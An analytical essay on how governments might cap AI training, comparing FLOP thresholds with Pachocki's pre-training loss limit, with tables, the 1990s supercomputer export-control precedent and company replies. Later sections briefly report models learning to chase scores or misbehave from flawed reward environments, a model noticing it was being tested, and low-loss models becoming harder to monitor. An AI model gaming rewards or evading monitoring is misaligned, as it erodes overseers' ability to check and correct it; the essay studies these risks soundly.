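In late 2026, the cost of regulation to smaller developers became a political dispute in the United States. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), a bill drafted by Anthropic would classify models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as frontier systems. Developers could still train above this threshold, but they would have safety duties if they did. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote in October that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

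Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, again called for federal legislation. Sacks argued that well-funded companies could absorb compliance costs more easily than smaller rivals, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). The article puts the threshold at about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP associated with leading models.

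An Anthropic spokesperson defended the proposals as a whole, saying the draft included "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on" (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, 2026). The draft would block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Blocking, the harshest measure, would therefore depend on how dangerous a model is, although developers that cross the compute threshold could still face costs. Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) quotes Amodei as wanting to reduce the risk from models built by "everyone in the industry", which is a reason to cover more than the few largest companies.

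Sacks is right that a fixed compliance cost is a greater burden for a small developer. A cost of $2 million per model would add 8 per cent to the price of a $25 million run but less than 0.1 per cent to that of a $2.5 billion run. Kumar and Manning's forecast also supports the prediction that a fixed threshold will cover more companies over time. But a company that can pay $25 million for a final run, and several times as much for the research behind it, is not a typical start-up. Even at the forecast's upper figure of 306 models by the end of 2028, the threshold would fall well short of covering most Silicon Valley companies.

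Kumar and Manning describe a threshold that would partly meet this objection. It would apply duties only to models within a set distance of the largest run so far. The number of new models covered would stay fairly stable, but a model large enough to carry duties one year could be exempt a few years later. They note that the choice of threshold depends on whether danger comes from a model's absolute compute or from its position relative to the frontier.

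A cap at 10^25 FLOP would restrict the leaders instead. But Sacks's objection would still apply to any licensing rules that came with a cap. For example, both proposals for a cap of 10^27 FLOP would require a licence for runs of 10^25 FLOP or more, so a developer could face the fixed costs of a licence for a run a hundredth the size of the leaders'.

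## How a schedule would be set and adjusted

Supporters of the three caps also disagree about whether a government can find the right number in time. Officials have to choose a fixed cap only once, but to adjust a declining or rising cap well, they need to know how much training methods have improved since the last change. The companies that know this usually gain by keeping it secret.

### Why efficiency is hard to observe

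AI companies generally keep the training compute of their models secret from competitors. When Anthropic disclosed how little compute it had used to train most of its 2026 models, its co-founder Sam McCandlish admitted that the disclosure hurt the company competitively, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals but can't be sure, because it doesn't have their figures.

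A government could order companies to report their FLOP totals, but it would find their methods much harder to assess. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) illustrates the difficulty. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had unusual access to Anthropic. It could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to interpret it. Published estimates of yearly efficiency gains would not help officials much either, because they range from less than twofold to 60-fold.

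Gains can also go unnoticed until a company trains a model that uses them. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pre-training loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. An official who extended the earlier trend in February would have expected the next nine months of progress to take more than five years.

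The LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a mundane explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pre-training for two years, and Greg Brockman described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If that is right, the methods had been improving all along, and anyone who measured progress from finished models would have underestimated it before March and overestimated it afterwards.

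### Assuming threefold gains when the truth is tenfold

Suppose a government wants to stop new models from becoming more capable. It starts with a cap of 10^26 FLOP and cuts it threefold a year, but efficiency actually grows tenfold. After t years, the best permitted model has

(10 ÷ 3)^t

times the effective compute the government intended.

| Year | Cap the government sets (FLOP) | Cap it needed (FLOP) | Effective compute compared with the intended level |
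|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 10^25 | 3.3 times |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 10^24 | 11 times |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 10^23 | 37 times |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 10^21 | 410 times |

If the government had started with a tenfold safety margin and expected it to last, the margin would be gone in 1.9 years. Officials could make the same mistake with a fixed cap. They might expect models at the cap to have 27 times their original effective compute after three years, when the models would actually have 1,000 times.

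Correcting the error also affects who can reach the frontier. If officials discover it after two years, they have to cut the cap elevenfold at once and tenfold every year after that. Companies that trained at the looser limit just before the correction could keep their models, but a developer that arrived a month later could not legally match them. A declining cap that began level with the best existing model, and so let every developer match that model, would then start to keep newcomers from the frontier. Companies that expected a correction would also hurry to finish their largest permitted run before it came.

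The opposite mistake lets models trained before the cap extend their lead every year, but a government that fears catastrophe more than a concentrated industry may still prefer to err that way.

### Who may change the number

How quickly a cap can be corrected depends on who makes the correction. Dalrymple's cap would rise a little every day, except when an expert board voted to lower it after a discovery. In MIRI's treaty, the technical body updates the limits, but the United States and China can each veto a lasting change.

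The EU and California have rules for revising their reporting thresholds, and a government could use similar ones for a cap. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can amend the 10^25 FLOP threshold by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. The Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware among the reasons for doing so. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, has three months to block the change and can extend that to six. The Commission can also decide that a particular model below the threshold poses systemic risk, and the provider of a model above it can argue that its model does not.

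California's SB 53 gives officials only an advisory role. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions, including the 10^26 FLOP threshold for a frontier model. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will cover them and whether outsiders can verify this. The threshold changes only if the legislature passes a bill.

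| Rule | Who makes a lasting change | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Dalrymple's expert board | The board, by vote | The cap rises daily |
| MIRI's technical body | The body, subject to American and Chinese vetoes | The cap stays the same |
| EU AI Act | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | The threshold stays the same |
| California's SB 53 | The legislature, after the department's advice | The threshold stays the same |

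A cap based on old measurements of efficiency would be too high, even if the measurements were perfect when officials made them. If efficiency grows by a factor of a each year and a change to the cap takes L years, the new cap will be too high by a factor of a^L when it takes effect.

| Time from measurement to change | Efficiency grows 3-fold a year | 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times too high | 1.8 times |
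| 6 months | 1.7 times | 3.2 times |
| 1 year | 3 times | 10 times |
| 2 years | 9 times | 100 times |

The EU's objection period alone could last six months. California needs an annual report and then a bill, so even a quick change would take about a year. An expert board could vote within days, but only if someone reported the discovery to it.

Delay in lowering the cap favours whoever has the best new methods, since they can train stronger models under the old cap. Under MIRI's treaty, the beneficiary could be the government whose companies lead in algorithms, and it would also hold a veto. Dalrymple's board would have fewer opportunities to stall, but many of the people qualified to judge a new training method work for the companies that would lose from a cut. If a government instead wrote annual cuts into law and required a vote to stop them, delaying that vote would favour the owners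 of models trained before the cap.

Discretion over individual cases tends to favour companies that can afford lawyers and already know the regulator. The EU's power to look beyond the FLOP count makes sense for a reporting rule, because it lets officials include efficient models that fall below the threshold. If officials had the same power over a ban, a large developer would probably find it easier than a start-up to argue that its training run was safe enough for an exception.

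But a company sometimes lobbies for a threshold that isn't the best one for it. Anthropic supported SB 53 but has asked since June 2026 for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other companies, according to IT之家, because its efficient models would fall below a higher one. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single run, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). California's first recommendation is due within weeks of that disclosure.

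### Export limits on computers in the 1990s

The United States has tried before to keep a regulatory limit up to date with advances in computing. During the 1990s it measured computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, and required a licence to export the fastest ones. In 1994 it raised its definition of a supercomputer from 195 to 1,500 MTOPS. In October 1995 President Clinton announced different limits for four groups of countries. The next table shows the limits for the third group, which included Russia, China, India and Pakistan.

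| Announced | Military buyers (MTOPS) | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The limit for military buyers rose 95-fold in a little over six years, an average of about one doubling a year. But the White House announced no increase for almost four years and then five in two and a half years.

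The government's main reason was that it could not control machines that anyone could buy. In a 1995 study commissioned by the government, Stanford researchers argued that a limit below the performance of widely sold computers was unenforceable. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found in 1998 that the study had little empirical evidence for this conclusion.

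Computer makers pressed hardest for higher limits. They argued that the rules would cost them sales without keeping the technology from anyone, and they formed a lobby called the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports. In 1999 Apple ran an advertisement boasting that the US government classed its new Power Mac G4 as a weapon.

Members of Congress who worried about security pushed for tighter controls, especially after Silicon Graphics computers turned up at a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. A 1997 law required exporters to notify the government before selling machines above 2,000 MTOPS to the third group of countries. The president could raise that level only after a 180-day wait. By the end of that wait, a limit that needed to double every year would be too low by a factor of 1.4. Congress cut the wait to 60 days in 2000. In December of that year, the General Accounting Office concluded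 that controls on individual machines were ineffective because buyers could link many smaller ones. In 2006 the Commerce Department replaced MTOPS with a different measure.

The precedent is more encouraging for supporters of a rising cap than for supporters of a declining one. Each change in the table raised the limit, as computer makers wanted, and the computers on sale in shops showed that the old limit was out of date. Officials who wanted to lower a training cap would have to act against the industry's wishes, and much of their evidence would be in companies' private code. If developers lobbied as computer makers did, a declining cap would probably fall too slowly, and a cap meant to rise slowly might rise fast.

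### Limiting loss instead of FLOP

A government could avoid estimating efficiency if it limited what training achieves instead of the compute that training uses. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a measure that AI researchers already use. During pre-training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Pre-training loss is the average of the negative logarithm of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, and perplexity is another way to express it:

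loss = −(ln p_1 + ln p_2 + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

perplexity = e^loss

Here p_1 is the probability the model gave to the first correct token, and N is the number of tokens in the test. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. Its loss is the logarithm of 4, or about 1.39. Better models have lower scores on both measures.

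OpenAI tests its models on internal source code that it keeps out of their training data. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) gives the loss on this code as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that solved a series of open mathematical problems. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 for the recent model.

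Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would promise not to train past a first shared limit until they met a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. They would then agree on the next limit. One possible milestone is a successor to today's method of monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

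OpenAI may reach that range soon. 机器之心 puts the loss of OpenAI's unreleased November model at 0.732. At the pace Cotra and colleagues measured for 2026, getting from there to 0.70 would take about two and a half months, compared with a year and a half at the earlier pace.

### Why a loss limit acts like a declining cap

According to scaling laws, loss depends on effective compute, so a limit on one is also a limit on the other. Suppose a model reaches the limit at an effective compute of C*. A developer whose algorithmic efficiency is A can then legally use at most

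C* ÷ A

If a developer's efficiency triples, the most FLOP it can legally use in a pre-training run falls to a third, and if its efficiency grows tenfold, the limit falls to a tenth. Because the FLOP limit adjusts to efficiency without anyone having to forecast it, the 37-fold error in the earlier example would not arise.

The formula also uses each developer's own efficiency, whereas a declining FLOP cap sets one number for everyone. An entrant with year-old methods stays threefold behind in effective compute under such a cap, as in the earlier example, but under a loss limit it can catch up by using three times as many FLOP. A loss limit is therefore better for developers with money and old methods, and the leaders gain less from secret pre-training algorithms.

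Choosing the limit is still difficult because nobody knows the floor below which loss cannot fall. OpenAI's loss fell from 0.904 with GPT-4o to 0.761 with GPT-6.2 Astra. Gundlach and colleagues assume a rate at which the part of the loss above the floor shrinks as effective compute grows. At that rate, this drop took a threefold increase in effective compute if the floor is zero, a 17-fold increase if it is 0.5 and about a 210-fold increase if it is 0.65. Officials who lowered the limit by another 0.05 would therefore not know how much progress they were allowing.

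A developer can calculate the FLOP in a run beforehand, but it learns the loss only as training proceeds. It can forecast the loss from smaller runs, and an inspector could test the unfinished model. But loss often falls quickly near the end of a run, when developers make smaller adjustments to the parameters. A developer could stop just before that stage to stay within a limit on loss, then finish the training secretly later. If the loss turned out lower than forecast, the developer could already have a forbidden model by the time anyone found out.

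### Comparing scores between companies

The score depends on how a company divides text into tokens. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Anthropic's loss per token is therefore lower for the same quality of prediction. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000. If the first divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the second into 1,300, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.77. A common limit on loss per token would stop the second company long before the first.

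OpenAI staff replied that the company had not made a specific proposal and that adjusting for different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, is not hard. For example, a regulator could divide the total loss by the number of characters. The problem may also affect OpenAI's own series, since the company changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports a concern that the published figures don't correct for this change.

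The choice of test data could also matter. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that OpenAI measures loss on code, which recent models see more of in training. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tested 19 models on code, web text and a mixture of other data and got similar results from all three. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build one test set for every frontier company.

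A harder problem is that a company could raise its score on purpose. Larsen and colleagues describe a model that gives zero probability to every token containing the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. An auditor would spot that trick, but subtler ones may look like ordinary research. 机器之心 lists several that Kaplan worries about, such as changing the last stage of training, adding a second training objective or switching to a type of model that doesn't predict the next token. A company would lose almost nothing by using these tricks, because customers don't pay for low loss.

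Loss can also be misleading when nobody is cheating. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) finds that perplexity does not always favour the more accurate model, because it also depends on how confident the model is. Suppose one model answers 85 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly and is always 99 per cent sure. Another answers 80 per cent correctly and is always 80 per cent sure. The first has a loss of 0.70 and the second has a loss of 0.50, because loss heavily penalises confident mistakes. A rule against models with a loss below 0.60 would therefore forbid the less accurate model and allow the more accurate one.

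Auditors could reduce the problem by reading a company's training code and inspecting its data. Larsen and colleagues also suggest giving a suspect model extra training to bring out abilities the company may have hidden. They expect auditors to notice gross manipulation, though they admit it may be unclear what counts as manipulation.

### Progress after pre-training

Pre-training loss doesn't measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning, and this omission matters more than the choice of tokenizer. The next table gives figures that 机器之心 reports from Kaplan's article. The capability score is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The two companies measure loss on different data, so their loss figures can't be compared.

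| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI's o1 and o3 learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning, and they score far above GPT-4o with practically the same loss. A loss limit of 0.89 would have forbidden GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the stronger model, as 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) also notes. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, pre-training changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years later, so a limit slightly below GPT-4's loss would hardly have constrained the company in that time.

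Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on loss, using 19 models with published parameters that appeared between January 2025 and July 2026. With loss held constant, capability rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best models of this kind. That is 52 per cent as fast (95 per cent interval: 35 to 75 per cent), so a limit on loss would at best roughly halve the pace. Ivanov is not sure that the result applies to the leading companies, especially if a limit made them put all their effort into post-training.

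Kaplan thinks this shift would itself be dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards, and a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores or misbehave. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. Among four Anthropic models that entered post-training at the same time, the misbehaviour score in the company's automated tests fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Claude Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. This is weak evidence that better pre-training makes models safer, because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to realise it was being tested.

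Letting loss fall is risky too, because models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Pachocki's limit addresses this danger directly. Kaplan accepts the danger is real but argues that the AI systems that monitor models can improve along with them. Neither company has shown which risk is greater.

### Replies from Anthropic and the AI Futures Project

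Anthropic would keep loss as an early warning and add measures of what finished models can do. According to 机器之心, these include a general capability score, tests of how well a model evades monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A company can lower its capability score only by selling a worse product or by cheating in a way that auditors are more likely to catch. But it can measure that score only after training, so officials would learn that a model was over the limit even later than with loss.

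Outside evaluators working inside the companies would check the results, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to admit them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also suggested that companies wait some days before using a newly trained frontier model for capability research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how a company divides its compute. These figures would be more informative to whoever adjusts the cap than the FLOP used in a single run, but evaluators would find it hard to defend a decision in public if they had to accept redactions like METR's. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, similarly thinks that AI's share of development work and progress in monitoring deserve at least as much attention as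 performance scores.

Larsen and colleagues call the perplexity limit good, but less good than other ways to slow AI. They find it plausible that a company could turn one of today's pre-trained models into a superhuman AI researcher through post-training alone, and that this researcher could then design smarter systems despite the limit. They would also like to restrict research on pre-training algorithms, to reduce the overhang. They still favour adopting the limit as a first standard that companies could tighten, provided a reasonable third party enforced it, though Pachocki's post doesn't name one.

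Zach Stein-Perlman, in a reply to Davidmanheim, would rather restrict AI research as a whole, and doubts that anyone will soon find strong evidence that it is safe to go past a limit. A lack of such evidence would be a serious problem for a rule that ties each new limit to a milestone. The companies waiting at the limit would gain most from a decision that they had met the milestone, and they would also know the most about the evidence. Deciding whether to go past a limit would depend on judgement as much under Pachocki's proposal as under a FLOP schedule.

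### Who could reach a loss limit

A limit at a loss of 0.70 would be beyond OpenAI's best known model, so no company would start with an advantage in pre-training that others could never match. Followers would catch up as training became cheaper. Suppose a run that reaches the limit takes 10^26 FLOP at first and costs $250 million, and each dollar buys 1.3 times as many operations each year as the year before. The next table gives the cost of reaching the same loss in later years.

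| Yearly gain in efficiency | Cost after three years | Cost after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | $28 million | $6.4 million |
| 3-fold | $4.2 million | $280,000 |
| 10-fold | $110,000 | $670 |

Under a fixed cap of 10^26 FLOP, a run at the cap would still cost $67 million after five years. A loss limit therefore lets many more developers reach the frontier, including those who rely on public methods that improve only 1.6-fold a year. In the earlier example, all five developers would reach the loss limit within 1.6 years, as they did under the declining cap.

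Going past the limit would also cost those developers little more than reaching it. Auditors can read the code and data of a few frontier companies but not of thousands of small ones. backslashN fears that the small training runs behind recent Claude models have already brought us closer to the day when a dangerous model can be trained on unmonitored clusters. If the limit were only an agreement among the leading companies, a follower that had not signed could legally overtake them.

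Entrants that reached the loss limit would match the leaders only in pre-training. A FLOP cap can count the compute used in reinforcement learning, but a loss limit does not restrict it. The largest companies could keep adding reinforcement learning tasks and compute, so an entrant might reach the same loss for a few million dollars and still have a much weaker model.
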